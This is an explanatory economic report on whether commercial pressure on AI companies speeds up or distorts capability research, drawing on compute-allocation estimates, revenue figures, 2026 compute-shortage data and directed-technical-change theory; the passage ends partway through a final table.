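# Is commercial pressure on AI companies speeding up or distorting AI capability research?

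## What pressure do AI companies face, and what would speeding up or distorting research mean?

AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and China's DeepSeek both do research and run a business. Their capability research aims to build models that can solve harder problems, work longer without help and make fewer mistakes. Their business is selling the use of those models, which puts them under commercial pressure to keep prices near those of their rivals, find more customers, and earn back what investors have put into chips and data centres. Narayanan and Kapur, in *Up the Stack*, an essay on the economics of the industry, cite an estimate of $4–8 trillion for AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. The need to repay sums like that could change how fast capability research goes and what researchers work on.

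### Why each answer costs money

A language model consists of numbers, often hundreds of billions, which determine how it responds to a text. Training sets those numbers. A computer repeatedly gives the model a piece of text or a task, scores the result, and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the next score, until the model performs well. Inference means running the trained model to produce answers. Both use compute, or computing power, which people measure in arithmetic operations, chips or money.

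Models read and write text in tokens, short pieces that are often parts of words, and companies usually charge by the million tokens. As a rule of thumb, writing one token takes two arithmetic operations for each number the model uses. A model using 100 billion numbers therefore needs about 200 billion operations per token, or about 100 trillion for a 500-token answer, and it needs as many again for the next customer's answer. By contrast, once a company has written a spreadsheet program, another copy costs it almost nothing. Narayanan and Kapur give this as one reason business software has earned gross margins of 75% or more for decades.

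The bill grows when customers use agents, models that work through a task in many steps and reread their earlier work at each step. OpenRouter is a platform that gives software developers access to models from dozens of companies. In October 2026, the average agent request on the platform had 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for requests that appeared to come from a person, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026).

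Research compute is the compute a company uses to develop models rather than to serve customers. It covers running experiments, generating training data, and training models, including the final training run that produces the released version. Research also involves a lot of inference, since researchers have to run a model to test it, and the same chips could often be used for either research or serving customers.

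### Where the pressure comes from

Price competition became much sharper in 2026. Using data to late 2025, Demirer found that the price of using a model as good as the best of 2023 had fallen about a thousandfold, but the average price customers paid per token had stayed roughly constant. Between January and late November 2026, that average fell by 84% on OpenRouter as customers used cheap models for more of their work.

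Most of the cheap models are open-weight, meaning that the developer publishes the model's weights and anyone with the hardware can run it and sell its answers. Open-weight models' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 31% in the first week of December 2025 to 78% in the last full week of November 2026. *人类已经不是 AI 最大的用户* (Zhang, 2026) reports that seven Chinese developers accounted for 83% of the year's open-weight tokens. It also gives the prices behind the shift. A million tokens cost about $0.02 in practice from DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and about $0.59 from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, nearly thirty times as much. *Chinese AI models now capture up to 46% of US enterprise token* (Park) reports that Chinese models handled 4.5% of US companies' tokens on OpenRouter in the first half of 2025, and at least 30% in every week from February 2026 to the middle of the year.

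These shares overstate the cheap models' lead. OpenRouter's figures leave out developers' direct sales, consumer apps, and models that companies run on their own machines (Yicai Global, *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th Straight*, 2026). A platform built for switching between models probably also attracts customers who like to switch. Token counts also don't measure income. Closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, still took nearly three-quarters of the money spent on OpenRouter. Vercel, which runs a comparable platform, recorded a similar split in August 2026, when open-weight models had 56% of the tokens and 14% of the spending (Kitson, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, 2026).

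Still, the cheap models are moving into expensive work such as programming. In January 2026, Anthropic received 76% of OpenRouter customers' spending on programming. By November, Zhang reports, its share had fallen to 39%, and three Chinese developers (Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek) together had 34%, up from 4% a year earlier.

Narayanan and Kapur expect the squeeze to get worse as the industry matures. When several firms sell something that buyers regard as interchangeable, each can gain by undercutting the others, until the price falls to the cost of producing one more unit. Economists call this the Bertrand paradox. If the unit is a token, a price at that level covers inference but not training. The AI market seems roughly to fit these conditions, since customers can switch suppliers easily and several companies' models perform similarly. As of March 2026, four companies were within 25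 points of one another in a rating based on human votes, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that competition is shifting towards cost, reliability and performance in particular domains.

Companies can still charge more for a better model, but not for long. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time. The policy writer Dean W. Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), says companies recoup a significant fraction of its training cost in the few months after release, before rivals catch up and margins shrink. Ball gives no figures, and he was arguing against government limits on access to new models. Usage data are consistent with his claim. In November 2026, 84% of OpenRouter's tokens went to models less than three months old. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports a half-life of six weeks for models on Vercel.

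Kitson gives some evidence on spending, which is closer to income. The share of all spending on Vercel's platform that went to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's premium model, fell from 13.2% in July to 4.9% in August. Nine in ten of the teams using it had cut back, and the most common replacement was Anthropic's own Opus 5, at about half the price per token. So a company can shorten the time its own model earns money, and may prefer that to having a competitor do it. These figures don't show how much of its training cost any model has earned back, which companies rarely publish.

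AI companies also face pressure to sell widely. Narayanan and Kapur calculate that if the industry earns a net margin of 5% and has five years to recover the $4–8 trillion, it would need revenue of $16–32 trillion a year, the upper end being about a quarter of the world's annual output. No single line of business could supply that much, so the companies are moving from bare tokens into finished products, engineers who rebuild a customer's way of working, and agents marketed as "digital workers", whose potential market is everything that employers spend on labour. Narrow models can sell too. Kitson reports that Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that makes structured decisions inside other software and writes no free text, reached almost 13% of Vercel's paying teams within a day, a record for the platform. The need for breadth seems to come more from the size of the investment than from what customers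 want.

### Faster than what?

Commercial pressure speeds up capability research if capabilities improve faster than they would in some alternative world. The answer depends heavily on the alternative.

Whether commercial pressure speeds up AI research depends on what it is compared with. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the need to sell takes up a fifth of researchers' time but triples the research budget. If a patron would otherwise give the same laboratories the same tripled budget and ask for no products, researchers would have that fifth of their time for research, so the pressure has probably slowed them down. If AI research would otherwise have no customers and depend on public grants, the pressure has probably sped it up a great deal. People who disagree about whether commerce accelerates AI may be making different comparisons. A third comparison, with an industry that sells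 as much as today's but faces no low-priced rivals, would separate the effect of price competition from the effect of having revenue at all.

### Three yardsticks for distortion

Commercial pressure distorts research when it shifts work away from what would best meet a stated standard. One possible standard is capability progress. By that standard, pressure distorts research if the same people and chips, used differently, would have produced more capable models. This may happen when a team drops a slow but promising project to polish next month's release.

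Scientific and social value is a broader measure of research. It favours work that adds most to knowledge or to people's lives, whether or not anybody will pay for it. By this measure, a modest model that helps diagnose a disease of poor countries can rank above one whose large gains in capability go to trivial uses.

Variety of approaches means how many different ideas receive serious effort. Nobody knows which design will turn out best, so a field that puts all its effort into one is taking a risk, even if each company's choice is sensible on its own.

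A single decision can affect the speed, variety and social value of research differently. Suppose a company has twenty researchers free, who could either halve the cost of running its present kind of model or try to build an unproven kind that learns from very little data. Customers want lower prices, so the company chooses to cut costs. This also makes its own experiments cheaper, so it can run more of them, and over the next few years its models improve faster than they would have if the twenty had worked on the riskier project. But research becomes less varied, because those researchers aren't working on the unproven design. The effect on social value could go either way. Lower prices let more people afford to use the model, but one that learned from little data might have helped with rare diseases, for which little data exists.

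### What economic theory predicts

The British economist John Hicks proposed in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that when one input becomes more expensive relative to others, firms direct invention towards using less of it. If wages rise, for example, they look for machines that save labour. Economists call this induced innovation. W. E. G. Salter objected in *Productivity and Technical Change* (1960) that firms want to lower their total costs, so a dollar saved on labour is worth no more to them than a dollar saved on anything else.

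Daron Acemoglu put the idea on a firmer footing in *Directed Technical Change* (2002) by treating research as an investment that firms make for profit. Two forces then act on its direction. Inventions that serve a scarce input are attractive because what that input produces sells at a high price, and inventions that serve an abundant input are attractive because there is more of it to use them on. Which force wins depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily firms swap one input for another when relative prices change. Let C be the amount of compute and L the amount of skilled labour. With existing technology held fixed, the profit from inventions that make compute go further, relative to the profit from inventions that make labour go further, is proportional to

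(C/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

Halving the supply of compute relative to labour doubles the relative reward for getting more from each unit of compute if the two inputs substitute poorly (say σ = 0.5, which makes the exponent −1). It reduces that reward by about 30% if they substitute well (say σ = 2, which makes the exponent ½).

σ is presumably low in serving customers, because extra staff cannot do a chip's calculations. The theory therefore predicts that when compute is scarce, companies will direct research towards getting more answers out of each chip. The prediction is less certain for research itself, because a good researcher can sometimes design an experiment that needs fewer runs. Under Acemoglu's market-size force, inventors will also follow spending, and by November 2026 agents accounted for 54% of spending on OpenRouter.

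Developments with agents fit the prediction. Agents reread the same material repeatedly, so companies have worked on caching, which stores the results of earlier processing for reuse. Zhang reports that the cached share of agents' input on OpenRouter rose from 55% at the end of 2025 to 91% in November 2026. But Salter's objection applies, since companies would welcome this saving even if chips were plentiful. China might be a more telling case, because American export controls made the largest chip clusters unavailable there. In *The AI ‘death zone’ is here and most corporate AI strategies are* (2026), the investor Mark Minevich argues that Chinese laboratories responded with more efficient designs. However, he also mentions state support, and the two countries differ in so many other ways that the comparison is only weak evidence.

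The theory deals more with the direction of research than with its pace. A team that switches from developing new abilities to cutting the cost of serving models may slow capability progress at first, then speed it up later if the savings free chips for experiments.

Acemoglu's later work explains how profit-seeking research can take a socially poor direction. Firms earn money from buyers, so they tend to neglect benefits and harms to everyone else. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012), by Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion, Leonardo Bursztyn and David Hémous, models how an early lead reinforces itself in an economy with a clean and a dirty technology. If the dirty one starts ahead, improving it is more profitable, so firms improve it further and the gap widens, although society would be better off if they switched. *Diversity and Technological Progress* (2012), by Acemoglu alone,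 explains why a market may produce too little variety in research. If someone develops an alternative before there is demand for it, others may have built something better on top of the work by the time demand arrives, and they collect the profit. Expecting this, too few people develop alternatives. These models show that markets can misdirect research in these ways, but whether this has happened in AI is an empirical question.

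### Why the question is hard to settle

Settling whether commercial pressure speeds up or distorts AI capability research would require comparing today's industry with one that had the same talent and chips but no need to sell anything, and no such industry exists. The developers of the leading models either sell products themselves or belong to companies that do. The money that creates the pressure also pays for the research compute, so its good and bad effects occur together. University groups are under less pressure to sell, but they also have far fewer chips, which may fully explain any differences in their research. Comparing one company before and after it began to sell has a similar problem, because methods, staff and budgets changed in the same years.

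Companies also disclose little about their research. OpenAI's 2023 *GPT-4 Technical Report* left out the model's size, the hardware, the training compute and the makeup of the training data, and cited competition as one reason. Abandoned projects are even harder to see from outside, because a company has no reason to announce an idea it dropped when customers would not pay for it, and a competitor might pick up the idea if it were announced.

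## Does serving customers take computing power away from research?

In the short run, serving customers takes compute away from research, because a chip can't serve a customer and run an experiment at the same time. Over a year or two the effect is less clear, because customers' money can pay for more chips. A company could give research a smaller share of its compute every year and still do more research than before. Leaked accounts and stock-market filings show roughly how four companies divide their compute.

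### How companies divide their compute

The best figures for OpenAI in 2024 come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources behind AI development. Its estimate is based on documents that OpenAI gave investors in September 2024 and that journalists later saw. OpenAI expected to spend $3 billion on training compute that year and $1.8 billion on inference. It also listed $1 billion for research compute, but its accounts spread that cost over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which puts the year's actual research compute bill at $2 billion and total research and development compute at $5 billion. With inference rounded up to $2 billion, research and development makes up about 71% of the total. The documents included a forecast for the last quarter and presumably left out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

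In 2025 computing power was split roughly evenly between research and serving customers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI's audited accounts suggest a somewhat larger share for research. Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* and Quartz (2026) both report that OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion that year for research and development and $6.05 billion for "cost of revenue", the cost of providing what it sells. If both payments went entirely on compute, research received 64% of that spending. But the payments may also cover other things, and they leave out OpenAI's other cloud suppliers. Research's share seems likely to have been between half and two-thirds.

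| Company and period | Research compute | Inference compute | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8–2 billion | 71–74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about 50% (64% of payments to Microsoft) |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

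The figures for the other three companies also come from Epoch AI. It took Anthropic's research spending from a press report and estimated its inference spending from its gross margin. A 40% margin on revenue of $4.5 billion means costs of $2.7 billion, all of which Epoch AI treats as inference. The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, are more reliable because both had to publish detailed accounts when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

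Research gets the smallest share of computing power at the companies that sell the most. OpenAI's revenue was about $13 billion in 2025, while MiniMax and Z.ai each took in less than $60 million in the periods shown. Z.ai's research share is probably high partly because other companies can run its open-weight models at their own expense.

Most research compute goes to finding out what works. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. They estimated how many operations it took to train each released model, divided that by the number a chip performs per hour in practice, and multiplied the result by a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. The estimates are rough, and one video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about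 40% of MiniMax's training total. Without that model's family, MiniMax's share would be about 12%.

The other 77 to 90% pays for experiments, generated training data and models that are never released. When customers need chips urgently, a company can postpone an experiment more easily than interrupt a final training run needed for a launch. A shortage would therefore probably reduce exploratory work first, though the accounts don't break research down in enough detail to check.

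### A smaller share of far more chips

OpenAI's research share fell in 2025, but its total compute grew enormously. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how it estimated the growth. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres drew about 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 and 1.9 gigawatts a year later. Epoch AI converted the power into chips using the mix of processors that Nvidia was selling at the time, and expressed the result in H100-equivalents, each equal in capacity to one Nvidia H100 processor. OpenAI had about 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1,743,000 at the end of 2025. Multiplying by the research shares gives:

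- Research compute at the end of 2024: 0.71 × 386,000 ≈ 275,000
- Research compute at the end of 2025: 0.50 × 1,743,000 ≈ 870,000
- Research compute at the end of 2025 if the share had stayed at 71%: 0.71 × 1,743,000 ≈ 1,240,000

Research compute roughly tripled, while compute for serving customers grew nearly eightfold. Research ended the year with about 30% less compute than it would have had if its share of the total had stayed constant.

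The calculation applies shares of a whole year's spending to the chips OpenAI had on the last day of that year. If the research share was still falling during 2025, research had less than half of the computing power by December. The calculation also assumes that a dollar spent on research bought as much capacity as a dollar spent on serving. The chip counts are uncertain too. Epoch AI's alternative method, which starts from OpenAI's cloud bills, gives 506,000 H100-equivalents for the end of 2024, in which case research compute grew about 2.4 times. Research spending grew by about 60%, from $5 billion to about $8 billion. It grew less than compute because newer chips do more arithmetic per dollar, and because the December counts include chips that arrived too late to add much to that year's spending.

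The 30% gap depends only on the two shares, not on the number of chips. If research kept 64% of computing power in 2025, as the payments to Microsoft suggest, the gap was about 10% and research compute quadrupled.

The gap is between OpenAI and an imaginary company that had the same chips but served fewer customers. That company would have earned less and might not have been able to rent as many chips. By all these estimates, OpenAI's research had more compute than before.

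### The shortage of 2026

By spring 2026, several companies had more customers than they could comfortably serve. In April, Albergotti (2026) reported in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* that frontier labs feared they had bought too little compute. A few months earlier, investors had worried about a bubble. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce them was growing 3.4-fold.

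The supply estimate is more reliable than the demand estimate. Epoch AI estimated how fast Nvidia's newest chips could run Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model from Moonshot, and checked its method against 111 test runs of K2.6's predecessor. For demand, it relied on the number of tokens Google processes and an outside estimate of the number processed by all providers, both of which had grown about tenfold in a year. These counts include both large and small models, and small models need less computing power per token. If much of the growth came from small models, demand for chips rose more slowly than demand for tokens.

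Long requests strain the supply of chips most. Epoch AI calculated that the newest chips that existed at the end of 2025 could together generate 20 billion tokens a second if each request contained 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million if it contained 128,000. It estimated that programmers alone could demand between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. Agents' requests are much longer than people's, so a shift from chatbots to agents can cause a shortage even when there are plenty of chips for chatbots.

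Customers experienced the shortage through usage limits. In late March, heavy users of Anthropic's Claude models reported using up a five-hour allowance in 20 minutes, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*. Anthropic told subscribers that their allowances would run down faster at peak hours, and it stopped some outside tools from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. Axios' *AI's compute wars* reports that OpenAI responded by promising to double its limits.

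Caution was part of Anthropic's problem. A company has to order compute before it knows how many customers it will have, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said there was "no hedge on earth" against buying too much. The company has since bought heavily. Its compute cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, compared with $6.8 billion in all of 2025 (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

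OpenAI also began closing Sora, its video-generation product, that spring. Scientific American presents the closure as a sign that the pressure wasn't limited to Anthropic, and notes that four million developers a week were by then using Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. But the article quotes no explanation from OpenAI, so the link between the closure and the shortage is an inference. Even if the inference is right, OpenAI most likely moved chips from one product to another, which would have taken none from research.

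All of these cuts fell on customers. If companies had taken compute from research whenever demand rose, they would have had less need to annoy paying customers with limits. They seem to have protected at least some research compute and rationed the rest. This evidence is one-sided, because customers complain in public when they hit a limit, while a researcher whose experiment has to wait usually doesn't. Anthropic also schedules training around peak hours to reduce costs, according to an unnamed source cited by Axios. Research then uses fewer chips during the busiest hours and gets them back when demand falls, so research and customers compete for less compute than the yearly shares suggest.

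### Can researchers make up for missing compute?

How much a research programme suffers when it loses compute depends on whether something else can take its place. The elasticity of substitution, σ, which Acemoglu used to predict the direction of invention, measures this as well. Let K be a company's research compute and L its research labour, whether human or AI, with both equal to 1 before the loss. If the two matter equally to begin with, a standard formula for research output is

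R = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Suppose K falls to 0.7, the 30% loss calculated above for OpenAI. To bring R back to 1, the company needs 35% more research labour if σ is 2, and 75% more if σ is 0.5. If σ is below about 0.34, no amount of extra labour is enough, because the researchers have too few experimental results to work with.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first empirical estimate of σ for frontier AI research. In their baseline model, compute and labour are strong substitutes, but in an alternative model that accounts for the growing cost of experiments at frontier scale, σ is close to zero, so neither can easily replace the other.

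The difference comes from how large a model researchers need for their tests. Suppose an idea can only be tested on a model a tenth the size of the current best. When the best models become ten times as expensive to train, so does the test, and a research budget ten times as large pays for the same number of tests as before. If small experiments predict what will happen in large models, the first answer is closer to the truth, and a clever team can get by with fewer chips. Whitfill and Wu had limited data on research compute and wages, and they propose randomised trials as a better way to find out.

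Later economic models haven't settled the question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites Whitfill and Wu but covers only when AI can replace human thinking in research, and leaves experimental compute to future work. It does give another reason why a loss of research may slow progress less than expected. Research teams working in parallel partly duplicate one another's work, so progress grows in proportion to R^λ, where R is research output and λ is less than 1. If λ were 0.5, a 30% fall in research output would slow progress by about 16%.

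*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists experimental compute as a possible bottleneck, along with human labour, data, and compute for training and inference. Inference is on the list because AI agents that do research also run on chips. A company short of compute therefore can't make up for the shortage with AI labour as freely as it could with human labour. Serving more customers may leave it with fewer experiments and fewer AI agents to design them.

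Choosing better experiments is another way to get more from reduced computing power. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments on eight open-ended research tasks. Each model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent did the programming for every model so that programming skill wouldn't affect the comparison. Each attempt ended after 40 hours of H100 time or 120 hours of elapsed time. Twenty-four human experts also took part, at least two per task, and the best human attempt on each task was the standard for comparison.

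Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as that standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost per attempt. A 1.43-fold gain would offset a 30% loss of compute, so the central estimate more than covers such a loss, but the low end of the interval doesn't. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the best models on these tasks has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that. The newest models reach a good result with far fewer experiments, but the scores they reach by the end of an attempt are improving no faster than the old trend.

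These experiments were small. At the low end of Epoch AI's estimates, the final training run of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 used 40,000 H100s for 90 days, or more than 80 million H100-hours. TasteVal therefore can't show which of Whitfill and Wu's two models is right, because the models differ on experiments near that scale. A company that gets 2.3 times as much from each chip would also have got 2.3 times as much from the chips it gave to customers, so those chips are still a loss to its research.

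### Slowing research by serving more customers

In November 2026, Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposed slowing research down by giving more compute to customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an invented example in which a company cuts capability research from 66% of its compute to 20% and raises the share for serving customers from 19% to 51%. Most of the rest goes to safety work and checking for misuse. The 66% includes two percentage points for answering customers whose conversations the company then uses for training, because that compute serves both research and customers.

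Companies would regularly publish how they allocate their computing power, and an outside auditor would check the figures. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly any limit on AI research needs such audits, since a company could otherwise continue the restricted work on unmonitored chips. The audits would also replace the guesswork in the estimates above.

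The blog version of the proposal, by Larsen and Dean, gives a rough estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" by a year. The term means a period of very rapid progress once AI systems do most AI research themselves. Simple arithmetic gives a similar figure for compute. If a company's total quadruples every year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, a cut in the research share from 66% to 15% puts research compute behind by

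ln(66/15) / ln 4 ≈ 1.07 years

or about 13 months. A 20% cap puts it behind by about 10 months. The delay arrives at once and then stays the same length for as long as the cap lasts. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, likewise credit caps with an immediate slowdown. Ideally they would combine a cap with a rule that companies may use only older models for AI research, which they expect to have more effect in the long term.

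This arithmetic assumes that total compute grows at the same rate whoever uses it, so that every chip given to customers is one fewer for research. Gan (2026) makes a similar assumption in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, where a lab divides a committed stock of compute among capability research, safety research and customers. The assumption is realistic over a few months because data centres take a long time to build. Some of the compute Anthropic has already ordered won't start arriving until 2028 or later.

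Even in the short run, though, a company can't move all of its serving compute to research. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025 ran Claude on other companies' cloud platforms, and notes that a developer may be unable to reassign those chips.

Over several years the assumption is weaker, because customers' payments help to buy more chips, but this would shorten the delay only slowly. Suppose serving more customers made a company's compute grow fivefold a year instead of fourfold. With research capped at 15%, the company would still need more than six years to match the research compute of one that kept research at 66% and grew fourfold. The proposal can therefore still work if revenue adds some compute, because the cap itself limits research. A company without a cap can spend its extra income on research.

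An AI company can also get chips that others are using. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five largest frontier developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, its rival xAI's data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Anthropic could serve more customers without cutting its own research, but xAI gave up chips that it might have used for research.

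Buying more computing power has become expensive, with the price of an hour on an AI chip rising about 30% in the first months of 2026, and AI companies may not be able to keep expanding so quickly. If OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20% of the world's AI compute and their share keeps growing by a third each year, they will have 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. By then they could hardly grow faster than the world's supply of chips, and a sudden rise in customer demand would be much more likely to take computing power away from their research.

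## Do product revenue and investment pay for faster research?

Revenue from AI products pays for part of the research behind the next models, and that share has grown quickly. In 2025, revenue covered less than half of what OpenAI and Anthropic spent, and investors supplied most of the rest. By mid-2026, Anthropic's revenue was large enough to pay for all its compute, including research compute. Investors still matter because they pay for data centres long before customers use them.

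### How better models pay for better models

When a company releases a better model, customers spend more. The extra revenue, and the investors it attracts, let the company rent more chips and hire more staff. Researchers then do more experiments and larger training runs, which produce a better model, and the process starts again.

Anthropic's 2026 finances show most of these steps. Its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). In late May it raised $65 billion from investors, according to Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026). Its quarterly compute bill rose from about $3.3 billion at the start of the year to nearly $10 billion by the third quarter. The last step is harder to show. Anthropic's later models were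 better, but its methods improved in the same months, so outsiders can't tell how much the extra compute contributed.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* puts the loop in mathematical form using elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. Let e(Y, C) be the elasticity of Y with respect to C, and let:

- C be the capabilities of AI models
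- A be the efficiency of algorithms (doubling A halves the training compute needed for a given capability)
- P be the pace at which researchers improve A
- T be training compute, and D be data
- E be compute for experiments, and K be compute for running AI agents that help with research
- Y be a company's revenue, or the output of the whole economy

Progress accelerates without any outside help if

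e(P, C) × e(C, A) / s + e(Y, C) × [e(C, T) + e(C, D)] + e(Y, C) × e(C, A) × [e(P, E) + e(P, K)] / s > 1

where s = 1 − e(P, A). The first term involves no money: better models help researchers find better algorithms. The second covers revenue that buys training compute and data. The third covers revenue that buys experiments and AI agents' time, which lead to better algorithms. Dividing by s allows for the effect of past discoveries on future ones. If good ideas become harder to find, s is larger and the first and third terms shrink.

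The second and third terms measure commerce's contribution, since both are zero if better models bring in no extra money. They can speed up research even when the total is below 1. Suppose a 1% gain in capabilities brings in enough money to raise capabilities by another 0.5%, which then pays for another 0.25%, and so on. The gains add up to 2%. If the total is above 1, each gain is larger than the one before.

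Researchers have measured only some of these elasticities.

| Elasticity | What it measures | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| e(C, T) | Effect of training compute on capabilities | About 6.5, from a comparison of many models |
| e(C, A) | Effect of better algorithms on capabilities | Also about 6.5, if better algorithms and more compute are interchangeable |
| e(C, D) | Effect of data on capabilities | Very little, because companies don't publish what they spend on data |
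| e(P, A) | Effect of past discoveries on the pace of new ones | Below 1 in historical studies |
| e(P, C) | Effect of better models on the pace of discovery | Almost none, apart from staff surveys |
| e(P, E) | Effect of experimental compute on the pace of discovery | Inconclusive |
| e(P, K) | Effect of AI agents' compute on the pace of discovery | No data on what companies spend |
| e(Y, C) | Effect of capabilities on revenue or budgets | Revenue figures, but no separate estimate of the part due to capabilities |

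The figure of 6.5 comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. At that value, ten times as much training compute adds about 15 points. The paper's rough calculation from the staff surveys gives about 0.6 for the first term. That is probably too high, because engineers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

The paper doesn't calculate the two commercial terms, but Anthropic's accounts allow a rough estimate of one part. Revenue would have to grow by about 17% per index point for the training compute it buys to push the total above 1 by itself. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew 31-fold between early 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025). That is revenue growth of 24% per point. A company that tripled its revenue every year, which is closer to the norm for AI companies,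 would have had revenue growth of only 9% per point if its models had improved as much.

Both results depend on the assumption that better models caused all of the growth, although some of it came from customers who were still learning to use AI. Anthropic probably also won customers from its rivals. That helps pay for Anthropic's research but leaves less money for its rivals' research, so the loop is weaker for the industry as a whole than for its most successful company.

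### Anthropic's revenue overtakes its compute bill

In *Anthropic's S-1, more on "Mo' Money & Mo' Problems"*, Parekh (2026) presents six quarters of accounts from Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus the company filed in October 2026 before offering shares to the public. In early 2025, Anthropic spent about $2.51 on compute and infrastructure for each dollar that customers paid. In the second quarter of 2026, it spent $0.48 per dollar and made an operating profit of $974 million, its first in those six quarters.

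These compute costs include research as well as serving customers. In early 2025, investors had to add at least $1.51 to each dollar from customers to pay for compute. A year later, revenue covered all compute costs, with 52 cents of each dollar left for salaries and everything else. The ratio of compute costs to revenue doesn't show how much of the improvement came from cheaper serving and how much from research growing more slowly than sales. But total compute spending rose about sixfold over those five quarters, so spending on both research and serving could have grown.

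The improvement partly reversed in the third quarter. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that revenue rose to $16.95 billion, but compute costs rose faster, to $0.58 per dollar of revenue. Anthropic blamed $5 billion of short-term compute. Short-term compute costs more than compute ordered years ahead, so a dollar of revenue buys less research when chips are scarce.

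Anthropic also reported an operating loss of $567 million for the quarter, which *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) links to short-term compute. *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026) mentions another cause, a non-cash charge of about $2 billion for matching charitable donations. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, so revenue roughly paid for the company's research even in an expensive quarter.

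### Did GPT-5 earn back its development cost?

A company's yearly accounts combine the income from its current models with the cost of developing the next ones. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and earns $2 billion the following year, after the cost of serving it. The model has paid for itself, but the company still loses money if it spends $5 billion that year on a successor. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both suggested that their companies' models earn more than they cost to develop.

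Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) checked the claim for GPT-5 in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, using press reports and statements by OpenAI. OpenAI doesn't publish revenue for individual models, so they counted all its revenue between the releases of GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.2 in December. In their revised estimates, revenue was about $6 billion and inference cost about $4 billion. That left a gross profit of about $2 billion, or 30% of revenue using unrounded figures.

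OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before it launched GPT-5. The model's gross profit covered about 40% of that in the four months before OpenAI replaced it. At that rate, covering the full amount would have taken about ten months. Within three months of GPT-5's launch, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it.

Gross profit also leaves out other operating costs, which Sevilla and colleagues put at $1 billion for non-research staff, $0.5 billion for sales and marketing, and $0.2 billion for legal and office costs. After these costs, OpenAI roughly broke even before paying for research, and it also reportedly owed Microsoft about a fifth of its revenue. By this stricter measure, customers paid for almost none of OpenAI's research in late 2025.

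The choice of four months is somewhat arbitrary, because GPT-5 drew on earlier research and some of the work on it will help later models. OpenAI also chose to serve free users, who accounted for 40–50% of its inference costs in 2025. Even if it had served only paying customers during GPT-5's four months and lost no revenue, its gross profit would have been at most about $4 billion, less than the $5 billion it had spent on research and development. An unprofitable model may still be a good investment, since it attracts customers and shows investors that the company is making progress.

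### Present revenue or hopes for the future?

Only current revenue comes directly from selling models. Investors decide how much to put in based on what they expect future models to earn, and a company could in principle raise some of that money without selling anything. Comparing revenue with total costs gives a rough idea of how much money came from each source.

| Company and period | Revenue | Total costs | Share of costs covered by revenue |
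|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | $34 billion | 39% |
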